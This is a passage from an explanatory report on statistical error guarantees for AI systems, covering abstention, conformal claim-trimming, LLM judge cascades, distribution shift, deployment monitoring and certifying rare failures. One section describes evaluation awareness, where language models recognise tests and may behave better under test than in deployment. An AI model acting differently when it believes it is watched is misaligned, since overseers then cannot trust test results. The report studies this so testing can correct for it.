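| Extracting data fields | 3% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Finding names in text | 46% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Factual questions | 62% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 42% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All tasks | | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

Nearly all the successes came from one task, extracting data fields into a fixed format, which the models already did well. Kotte notes that the data set for this task was built from templates and may be unusually regular. On the other three tasks, the best bound certified 8 of 628 configurations.

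None of the certificates that passed was violated on the test data in the main run. Over five splits of the data, the betting method issued 409 certificates and one was violated, though the splits reused the same examples.

Kotte's conclusion that difficulty depends on the ratio of base error to target, and not on the bound or the score, goes further than the evidence supports. For the 72-billion-weight model and a 10% target, the minimum leaves up to 84% of the news stories answerable, yet no configuration passed. Kotte tested that model with only two scores, both of which ranked errors hardly better than chance in the smaller models, so a better score might have made a certificate possible. Kotte also counts 35 certificates for cases in which the base error was above the target, so a base error above the target does not rule out a certificate.

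The choice of bound also matters. In an appendix, Kotte reports that a test using binomial probabilities certified 94 configurations. Its certificates failed in 1.25% of cases over the five splits, still far below the permitted 10%.

### Accepting more errors

A looser target is easier to meet, as the formula implies. Kotte certified the following shares of the combinations of model, data set and score, using the best of the three bounds.

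| Task | Target 30% | Target 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 16% | 28% |
| Factual questions | 8% | 13% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 11% | 19% |

At a 30% target, the 72-billion-weight model could label every news story, because its base error was 24%. Kotte suggests that targets like these are useful for triage. A bank might use such a model to decide which emails its staff read first, but the error rate would be too high to let it close fraud cases.

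The order of the bounds also changed. At a 40% target, Hoeffding's inequality certified 57 of the 179 combinations, betting 55 and Bernstein 48. The Bernstein bound includes an extra penalty for estimating the variance, and right-or-wrong losses vary a lot at these error rates. One model answered 222 trivia questions and got 21.6% wrong. Its Hoeffding limit was 29.8%, just under the 30% target, and its Bernstein limit was 31.6%. The exact binomial limit, which a developer could use for right-or-wrong answers, would be about 26%, well under the target.

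### Moving to another data set

Kotte also applied thresholds calibrated on one data set to another, going from news stories to social media posts or Wikipedia, or from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. With a 10% target, the error among answered inputs was too high in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the model answered almost nothing.

Base error on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so the minimum abstention rate ranged from a third to more than four-fifths. Adjusting the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 of 16 transfers, at all seven adjustment speeds that Kotte tried.

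A third method kept a running upper limit on the error and answered only when that limit was below the target. It never exceeded the target in the 16 transfers, but only because it declined every input. On easier problems, it extracted data fields for 65% of documents at a 10% error target and labelled 97% of news stories at a 40% target. The method also requires finding out whether each withheld output was right, which few deployed systems can do.

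The transfers are weaker evidence about shift than they look. By the paper's counts, no configuration for finding names or answering factual questions passed at a 10% target even on its original data, so it is unclear what guarantee, if any, the transferred thresholds had to begin with. The safer conclusion is that a threshold cannot meet the target when the model's base error on the new data is four to eight times that target, unless the model's score ranks errors very well.

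Milder changes can do less harm. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) took a system that judges chatbot answers, calibrated it on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although it declined to judge slightly more often.

### Removing claims from an answer

A long answer can be mostly right, so withholding all of it also discards the correct claims. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) have a language model split its answer into separate claims, give each a confidence score and delete those below a threshold. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold so that, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of the trimmed answers contain no unsupported claim.

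The experiments used GPT-4 on 50 inputs from each of three data sets. The best practical score counted how often each claim reappeared in five other sampled answers.

| Task | Fully correct answers before | After trimming | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

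An empty answer contains no false claims, so this guarantee counts it as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the threshold may be so high that answers become "uninformative or even empty". Most of the biographies lost about half their claims, and few lost all or none. Only 25–30% of the biographies were correct to begin with and the target was 80%, so at least half had to lose one or more claims.

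The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it by repeatedly calibrating on half of the 50 answers. With 25 calibration answers and a target of 80%, about one calibration set in ten would give a true rate below about 70%.

For other questions, meeting the guarantee can require removing many more claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the same score to answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, they could keep only 24% of the claims. Their first improvement was to learn a combination of four scores, chosen to keep as many claims as possible after calibration, which raised the share kept to 39%.

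Their second improvement lets the guaranteed probability vary between answers. The system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports the probability that all the remaining claims are true. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the system had to remove almost the whole answer to meet a fixed 90% guarantee, but could keep nearly all of it with a 63% guarantee. Most of the reported probabilities were between 50% and 85%, and they closely matched how often the remaining claims were all true. This is more informative than an almost empty answer, but a patient might reasonably not act on medical advice with a 63% chance of being free of errors.

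The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) returns a set of answers instead. It samples answers and discards poor ones until its confidence that the set contains at least one acceptable answer is high enough. According to *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025), the procedure uses the quality of each answer, the variety among them and its confidence in the set as a whole. Calibrating the rules for stopping and discarding controls how often the set lacks an acceptable answer.

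The user still has to work out which answer is acceptable. Mohri and Hashimoto object that such sets are hard to interpret and act on, which seems right for medical advice. The objection is weaker for computer code, because a program can run tests on every candidate. Sampling more answers also helps little with a question that the model almost never gets right.

### Passing hard cases to a stronger judge

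Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. Jung and colleagues accept a cheap judge's choice when its confidence score is above a threshold, pass other comparisons to stronger judges, and leave a comparison undecided if the strongest judge's score is also too low. They set the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing with exact binomial limits, to target a minimum rate of agreement with human preferences among the comparisons that the system decides.

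They estimated confidence by showing the judge example preferences from one annotator at a time and averaging its responses across several annotators. Each experiment below used 500 calibration comparisons, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Material judged | Target agreement | Comparisons decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
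| Chatbot answers | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The figures in the last column are close to the promised 90%. Only about half of the runs met the target on new data when GPT-4 was used alone with the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration data, without allowing for luck. With that shortcut, GPT-4 decided 57.7% of the summaries and 60.9% of the chatbot answers at the 85% target, so allowing for luck reduced the number of decisions only a little here.

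GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons. To reach 85% agreement, it therefore had to decline at least about 8% of them, but with the simple threshold it declined 39%. It would probably have agreed with people on roughly two-thirds of the comparisons it declined.

A system with this guarantee can also save money. At the 80% target, the full system cost about a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for everything. A version without GPT-4 cost about an eighth as much and decided 68.3% of the comparisons.

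### Tasks with several steps

When an agent takes a series of actions, a low error rate per step does not guarantee a low error rate for the whole run. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, about 40% of runs contain at least one error. If the errors are not independent, up to 50% of runs can. To guarantee with a union bound that at most 5% of runs contain an error, a developer would need a limit of 0.5% on the error rate of each step.

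The alternative is to treat the whole run as one case and count it as an error if it contains any serious mistake. The minimum abstention rate then applies to runs. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks correctly has a base error of 40%, so with a 5% target it must decline at least 37% of tasks. It also has to decline early enough, because if its confidence drops only after it has sent a payment, abstaining no longer prevents the error.

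If each step has its own threshold, changing the threshold at an early step changes which cases reach the later ones, so calibration data gathered under the old threshold may no longer be suitable. Kotte lists recent work on this problem, including a 2026 method intended to give a joint guarantee for all stages of a pipeline.

Removing claims is also harder in a chain of reasoning. Mohri and Hashimoto's criterion checks each claim separately against the truth, so it allows an answer that keeps a correct conclusion but deletes the steps that support it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore also requires the remaining steps to form a coherent argument. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) seeks to certify the opening part of a chain. This suits problems in which one early mistake invalidates every later step, though a correct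 beginning may not contain the answer the user wanted.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

All these procedures treat the calibration labels as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto prove their guarantee for any way of checking claims, whether by experts, paid crowd workers or an automatic fact checker. If the checker accepts a false claim, that claim counts as true in the guarantee.

They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as wrong. Counting subjective claims as wrong would have lowered the base rate of correct answers and forced the system to delete more claims. Their guarantee also assumes that GPT-4 neither adds nor changes a claim when it joins the remaining ones into a new text. They suggest showing users the separate claims so that users can check the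 new text against them.

An automatic grader can also be too strict. For factual questions, Kotte counted an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong. Part of the 80% base error on the Google questions may come from this rule. If so, the calculated minimum abstention rate is too high.

Questions of preference may have no correct answer. Jung and colleagues used the majority view of several annotators as the label for the summaries, but had only one annotator's choice for each chatbot comparison. When they collected more opinions, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on comparisons that the system decided, and 82% on those it declined. This suggests that the system abstains more often where people disagree more. But even on the comparisons it decided, a judge that always picked the majority's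 choice would disagree with a randomly chosen annotator about 10% of the time, and a better model could not remove that part of the base error.

A developer can allow for a lenient grader by adding two limits. The true error rate among answered cases is at most the error rate according to the grader plus the share of answers that the grader wrongly accepts. Suppose the limit based on the grader's verdicts is 5%. Experts then check 500 randomly chosen answers from the finished system and find 5 wrong ones that the grader had accepted. The exact binomial upper limit on the share wrongly accepted is 2.1% at 95% confidence, so the combined limit is 7.1%. The probability that this combined limit fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the two limits.

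The experts need to check answers that the system actually gave. If the grader and the confidence score come from similar models, the same fluent mistakes may score well on both. The threshold would then let through exactly the errors that the grader misses, and checking the grader on all outputs could overstate its reliability on the answers that users see.

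## For whom, and for how long, does the guarantee hold after deployment?

A certified error rate is an average over the kinds of input in the calibration set, so even if every calibration label is right, the rate can be far too low for one group of users. It can also become wrong for everyone once the inputs change. Developers can correct for either problem with extra information, such as labels from each group or correct answers collected after deployment.

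### A good average and a bad group

Suppose 90% of the emails the bank's filter decides come from personal customers and 10% from small businesses. The filter gets 1% of the personal emails wrong and 41% of the business ones. Its overall error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so it meets a 5% target but is nearly useless to small businesses. Labelling more emails in the same proportions would only confirm the 5% overall error.

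If the bank knows which groups matter, it can test each one separately. To get an exact binomial upper limit of 5% at 95% confidence, it needs 59 labelled business emails with no errors, or 153 with three. If it can't pick out business emails before labelling, it has to label about 1,530 random emails to find 153. To certify 20 groups at once with a union bound, it must cut each group's δ to 0.0025, and then even a group with no errors needs 117 labels.

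Split conformal prediction can also run separately within each group, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. For a target miss rate of 5%, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases. With fewer, the cut-off lies above every observed score and the procedure returns every possible answer. Even with 19, one calibration set in ten would give a miss rate above 11%.

### Why no method can cover every input

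A patient would like a guarantee for people exactly like her. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. They credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no method can guarantee 95% accuracy for each individual input under every distribution without giving trivial answers. When the outcome is a number and inputs vary continuously, such a guarantee requires prediction intervals that are infinitely wide on average.

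Suppose every email is either fraudulent or legitimate, and one email's exact wording is so rare that it almost certainly isn't in the sample. The sample can't rule out that emails with this wording are always fraudulent, or that they are always legitimate. The method must be right 95% of the time in both cases, so it must include each label with probability at least 95%. It therefore returns both labels, which means it abstains, at least 90% of the time.

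*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome at a given input. If the outcome is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, that average is the probability that the filter misjudges this particular email.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which holds for every group that makes up at least a share s of the population. A developer can meet it crudely by running the ordinary procedure with a target miss rate of αs instead of α. For example, if misses are at most 0.5% of all cases, they are at most 5% of the cases in any group with a 10% share. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. If α is 5% and the guarantee must hold for groups as small as 1%, the target becomes 0.05%, and the procedure returns every possible answer unless it has at least 1,999 calibration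 cases.

### Choosing the groups in advance

This result covers every possible group, including collections of people with nothing in common. Restricting which groups are covered makes useful guarantees possible, and Barber and colleagues measure how varied the remaining groups are by their VC dimension. If the groups are all the neighbourhoods of similar inputs, that dimension is one more than the number of values in each input. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 values, so with 1,000 calibration images, a guarantee for every sizeable neighbourhood is still no better than the crude method's.

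For a modest list of groups, *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) replaces the single cut-off with one that depends on the input. The method fits an adjustment for each group and adds up those for every group an input belongs to. Unlike Mondrian calibration, it allows groups to overlap, so it can cover small businesses, customers over 70 and emails in Polish at the same time.

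In every group, the sets contain the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. That probability exceeds 1 − α by at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1) times the group's share of cases, where n is the number of calibration cases. With α = 5%, 20 groups, 10,000 calibration cases and a group share of 10%, the limit is 2 points, so between 95% and 97% of the group's sets contain the correct answer. With only 1,000 calibration cases, the limit rises to 20 points, and the sets may be much larger than necessary. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found them significantly larger than optimal in its tests, and adds that the method has to compute a new cut-off for every input.

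Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires confidence scores to match actual frequencies within each listed group. For example, about 90% of a group's emails with fraud scores near 0.9 should be fraudulent. The bank therefore needs labels for each combination of group and score. If a group makes up 10% of emails and the bank sorts the group's scores into ten bands with equal numbers of emails, getting 100 labels in each band takes about 10,000 random emails. A weaker version, multi-accuracy, requires the scores to be right only on average within each group.

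### When the mix of inputs changes

A guarantee on the filter's error for small-business email would also cover its overall error if every email came from a small business. More realistically, small businesses' share of email might rise from 10% to 30%. The filter would still get 1% of personal emails and 41% of business emails wrong, but its overall error would rise from 5% to 13%.

Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change in frequency but any given input has the same chance of each label as before. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it by weighting each calibration case in proportion to the density ratio, which is how common such inputs are in deployment divided by how common they were in calibration. Here a business email gets a weight of 3 (30/10) and a personal one 0.78 (70/90). The new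 case also gets some weight, as if its score were infinitely high, and the cut-off is the lowest score at which the running total of the weights reaches the required share.

In a test on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of new cases without a shift and 82.2% under an artificial one. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from trial to trial.

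Coverage varies more because a few heavily weighted cases make up most of the total weight. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the bank's example, 1,000 calibration emails give an effective sample size of about 690. If business emails had been only 1% of the calibration set, it would be about 105. If the set had contained no business emails, weighting could not have made up for their absence.

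Outside experiments, the developer seldom knows the density ratio. They can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish unlabelled deployment inputs from calibration inputs, but the estimate may be poor for long texts or images. The assumption about labels is harder to check. If fraudsters start copying a newsletter that used to be harmless, the same wording becomes more likely to be fraudulent, and the developer can't detect this from the old labels. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to changes in inputs and labels together, but only within a class of changes chosen beforehand.

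### Drift of an unknown kind

Engineers may be able to bound the size of a change in the distribution even if they don't know what the change will be. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A mistake by a fixed filter is an event, so the filter's error can rise by no more than this distance. When the business share went from 10% to 30%, the distance was 20 percentage points. That allows an error of up to 25%, compared with the actual 13%.

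This gives a rough estimate of how long the guarantee holds. The exact limit for the bank's original filter was 4.3%, and the bank's release rule allows up to 5.5%. If the distribution moves by at most one point a month, the limit could pass 5.5% after about five weeks.

Thresholds calibrated on old data have a similar problem. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. If the cases are independent and dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, then

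loss of coverage ≤ 2 × (sum of wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ).

Suppose the bank has the same number of labelled emails from each of the past twelve months, and the distribution moves by one point a month. Weighting all twelve months equally could lower coverage by up to 13 points. Using only the last two months could lower it by up to 3 points, but leaves only a sixth of the data. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the version that gave recent cases more weight stayed close to it. If there is no drift, fixed weights preserve the original guarantee, but badly estimated density-ratio weights do not.

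The distances must still be assumed, because estimating them is impractical without knowing the distributions. They can also be larger than necessary, because they can include changes that don't affect the scores, and the threshold depends only on the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference in the share of scores below any cut-off. It gives an example in which the total-variation bound allows coverage to fall by 200 percentage points, which is meaningless, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports 90% coverage in large samples.

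### Adjusting after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data at all. Their method keeps a working level a, which it uses in place of the target α when it sets the cut-off. After each case, it learns whether the set contained the correct answer and updates the level:

new a = a + γ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the answer was missing and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss makes the next set larger and a success makes it slightly smaller.

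Once a falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and a rises again. Similarly, a can't go far above 1. Since a equals its starting value a₁ plus γ times the sum of the differences α − miss, that sum must also stay within fixed limits. After T cases, the share of misses is therefore within (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ)/(γT) of the target α.

With the paper's settings, a 10% target and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. The guarantee therefore allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and one point after 18,100. Actual performance can be much better. On daily stock prices, a fixed level failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but with the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows varied about as much as expected by chance.

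The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A 10% miss rate over a year would allow 36 consecutive days of nothing but misses. The update makes such a run unlikely, because 23 misses in a row are enough to push *a* from 10% to below zero. The method then returns every possible answer, which counts as correct but is useless. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among answered cases, which stayed too high in 14 of Kotte's 16 transfers to other data sets. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods, but turning these into bounds on coverage requires the score distribution to be fairly smooth.

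A constant step size also keeps the cut-off moving when nothing has changed. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), suitably shrinking steps preserve the long-run guarantee for fixed, bounded scores, and let the cut-off settle if the data are independent draws from one distribution.

The method needs the correct answer after every case. A weather forecaster gets it automatically, but the bank doesn't. If the filter passes a fraudulent email and the customer never complains, the bank records a success and makes the filter less cautious.

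### Raising an alarm

Noticing that the error has risen takes fewer labels than correcting for every case. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, calculate an upper limit on the error before deployment and a lower limit on the average error since deployment. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit has to hold simultaneously at all times, because someone who repeats an ordinary test every week will eventually get a false alarm. With their limits, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

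The alarm responds only to changes that reduce performance by more than the tolerated amount. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned sets of labels, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerated 5 points. For handwritten digits, moving the digit within the picture harmed the network most, although a person would arguably find it the least harmful of the changes tested.

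However, an average over the whole period since deployment responds slowly to a jump in error. Suppose the bank sets its alarm line at 6.3%, its 4.3% limit plus a tolerance of 2 points. If the filter runs for 50 weeks with a 4% error and the error then jumps to 13%, the average doesn't pass the line until the eighteenth week after the jump, even if the bank labels every email. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step. If each weekly test has δ = 0.01, false alarms come at least 100 weeks apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for its own detector, the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

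The error can exceed the proven limit without the monitor raising an alarm, because δ limits false alarms but not missed ones. To keep a proven limit in force, the bank would need an upper bound on current error that holds at all times, and would have to stop the filter when that bound passed 5.5%.

The labels can arrive late, but they must be a fair sample of the cases the monitor covers. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use prediction-powered inference to reduce the number of true labels needed. Their false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the machine labels are. They point out that methods with no true labels depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate.

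| Method | What it offers after deployment | What someone must observe in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration per group | The target in each listed group, if nothing shifts | Which groups each input belongs to |
| Density-ratio weighting | The target under the new mix of inputs | Many unlabelled inputs |
| Fixed weights | The target plus an allowance for drift | Nothing, but someone must assume how large the drift is |
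| Adaptive conformal inference | The target as a long-run average | The correct answer after every case |
| Risk monitoring | An alarm that is seldom false | Correct answers for a random sample |

### Shifts that the system causes

Deploying a filter gives fraudsters a reason to change their emails. Suppose 4% of the possible wordings of a scam get past it. A fraudster who tries 50 unrelated wordings has an 87% chance that at least one gets through, and can then send that one to everybody. The 4% doesn't apply to those emails, because it was an average over wordings that nobody had selected for getting through.

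Density-ratio weighting doesn't automatically cover inputs that change in response to the system, because it treats the deployment distribution as fixed beforehand. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a separate setting, feedback covariate shift, in which the new inputs depend on the data used to build the system. Existing corrections for this shift also need the right weights. Getting them is realistic when the system chooses its own next inputs, as in a series of automated experiments, but a bank doesn't know the probabilities behind fraudsters' choices. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies coverage when people alter their inputs, and part of its analysis assumes that repeated alterations settle into a stable pattern. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need that assumption. Its long-run guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses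 the data sequence, provided the bank learns the correct answers.

Developers also change the model. A new version may give the same email a different score, so a guarantee calibrated for a threshold of 0.90 doesn't carry over to it. If the update didn't use the calibration emails, the bank can run the new version on them and recalibrate without any new labels. If a language model writes its own answers, someone has to grade the new ones, because the old grades apply only to the old answers. If a supplier updates a model without telling its customers, they won't know that their calibration is no longer valid.

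### Models that can recognise a test

A language model can also behave differently when it detects a test. This ability to tell tests from real use is called evaluation awareness. If the model's behaviour changes in this way, test cases and deployment cases are no longer exchangeable, even when both contain the same kinds of request.

Suppose a model takes a share h of test prompts for tests and mistakes a share f of real prompts for tests. Its error is e₁ when it believes it is in a test and e₂ when it doesn't. Then

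deployed error − test error = (h − f)(e₂ − e₁).

With h = 80%, f = 20%, e₁ = 1% and e₂ = 10%, the test error is 2.8% and the deployed error is 8.2%. A test with 10,000 prompts would give an exact upper limit of about 3.1%. More prompts would only bring the limit closer to 2.8%.

Researchers have measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The usual score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the best scores across nine frontier models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents. *EvalDetectBench* also shows that such scores depend on how researchers phrase the question and which model wrote the transcripts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

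Some language models can tell when they are being tested. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often understood their precise purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites similar reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their own models, but notes that the results are hard to compare because the three companies use different metrics. In the paper's own experiments on six models, a simple classifier used each model's internal activations to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, with a score above 0.7. Larger models may be better at recognising tests, as *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability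 grows with size.

These results roughly establish h and f, but not the difference between e₁ and e₂. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave no differently. But a test-set bound assumes that (h − f)(e₁ − e₂) is zero, and a high detection score removes one reason to believe it is.

The best remedy is to calibrate on real traffic. If the developer picks cases at random from the deployment logs and has people grade them after the model has answered, the model's answers can't depend on which cases are graded. This doesn't work for behaviour so dangerous that even one real instance would be unacceptable, so developers have to rely on artificial tests for it.

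### Checks before relying on a bound

The bank can check some of the conditions directly and others only in part:

1. Count the labels in each group that matters. Fewer than 59 can't support a 5% limit at 95% confidence, even with no errors.
2. Train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent ones, and try it on inputs it hasn't seen. If it clearly beats guessing, the inputs have changed. If it doesn't, the correct labels for those inputs may still have changed.
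3. Label a random sample of recent cases. If business emails have risen to 30% of the total, 200 recent emails will contain about 26 errors. The exact lower limit on the error is then about 9%, which is enough to withdraw the 5% claim.
4. Confirm that the running system has the same weights, prompt, sampling settings and threshold as the one that passed the test, and that no supplier can change them unannounced.
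5. Ask whether anyone gains from the system's mistakes and can keep trying until one occurs. If so, an average over past inputs says little about what that person can achieve.
6. For a language model, find out whether the calibration cases came from real use or from a test it might recognise.
7. Find out how long correct answers take to arrive, and for which cases they never do. If customers report fraud two months late, no monitor that relies on their reports can notice a new kind of fraud any sooner.

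## How small an error rate can be certified, and what have safety regulators accepted?

A fraud filter can be worth using even if it is wrong a few per cent of the time, but a system that steers an aircraft away from collisions needs a far lower error rate. For large airliners, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and its American counterpart accept a failure that could destroy the aircraft only if its average probability is about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Test-set bounds are still valid at such low rates, but using them to show that a system meets the requirement would take far more test cases than anyone can collect.

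### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true error is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The exact binomial limit is the largest p for which that probability is at least δ. With δ = 0.05, we solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so if there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

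| Limit to prove at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

A system's true error has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true error is half the limit, it gets through the shortest test without a failure only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it does so 74% of the time. The developer also has to choose the length of the test beforehand. Extending the test after each failure until the system passes gives it several chances, so the 95% confidence no longer holds.

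Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

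### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation regulators set the permitted failure rate according to how serious the failure would be. The table applies the rule of three to their usual figures.

| Severity of the failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
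| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342 years |

Even these figures assume that the test hours resemble real flights and that nobody changes the software during the test. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, used such calculations in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software at the required level. They found that models that extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults would also need impractical amounts of testing.

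In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and we consider all rates equally plausible before testing. A system with rate r survives t hours with probability exp(−rt), so a test of t hours without failure makes high rates less plausible by that factor. Averaging over the rates that remain, the chance of surviving a further s hours is

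t / (t + s).

After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is therefore 50%. After 10,000 failure-free hours, which is more than a year of continuous running, the chance of a further billion hours without a failure is about 1 in 100,000.

A neural network may make many decisions an hour, so the error rate permitted per decision can be far smaller than the rate permitted per hour. A camera system that analyses ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If any wrong decision could be catastrophic, the permitted error rate per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion. Engineers therefore have to design the rest of the aircraft so that a single wrong decision, or a short run of them, does no harm.

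### Evidence from outside the test

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation assumes almost no prior knowledge of the program, but engineers usually have some. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, considered assessors who already have some confidence that a program contains no faults. If they are 90% confident before testing, then after n tests without a failure, the probability that the program fails on the next case is at most about 0.04/n, whatever they believe about how often it would fail if it had faults. The worst case is a faulty program that fails about once in n cases, because it still has a fair chance of passing all n tests and fails often enough afterwards to matter.

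The prior confidence makes the result about 25 times better than starting with none, but reaching one in a billion still takes some 39 million tests. This reasoning suits a short program that someone has checked line by line or partly proved correct. It helps little with a network that misclassifies one image in a hundred, because that network certainly has faults.

Another approach is to use several systems and act only when they agree. If two networks each fail on one case in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one case in a million. An engineer could then test each network on a few thousand cases instead of testing the pair on three million.

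The independence assumption is the weak point. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs developed separately still tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each network independently fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each network's error is one in 1,000, as before, but both fail together on one case in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent across all inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million test cases and found that they failed together far more often than independence would allow. Networks trained on similar data also share many of their mistakes. Butler and Finelli pointed out that verifying independence at the required level would require observing joint failures, which are too rare to observe in testing.

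Engineers can also use importance sampling, which means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use and giving each result a correspondingly smaller weight. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

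Suppose dangerous encounters occur on one flight in 10,000. If a system handles 30,000 of them without failing, its failure rate within such encounters is below one in 10,000, so they contribute less than one failure per 100 million flights. But this result does not limit the failure rate on ordinary flights. Testing those to the same standard would take 300 million flights, unless engineers can prove that the system cannot fail on them. The method also requires knowing how common dangerous encounters are, and a simulator that reproduces the failures that would happen in the air.

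### Forecasting a language model's rarest answers

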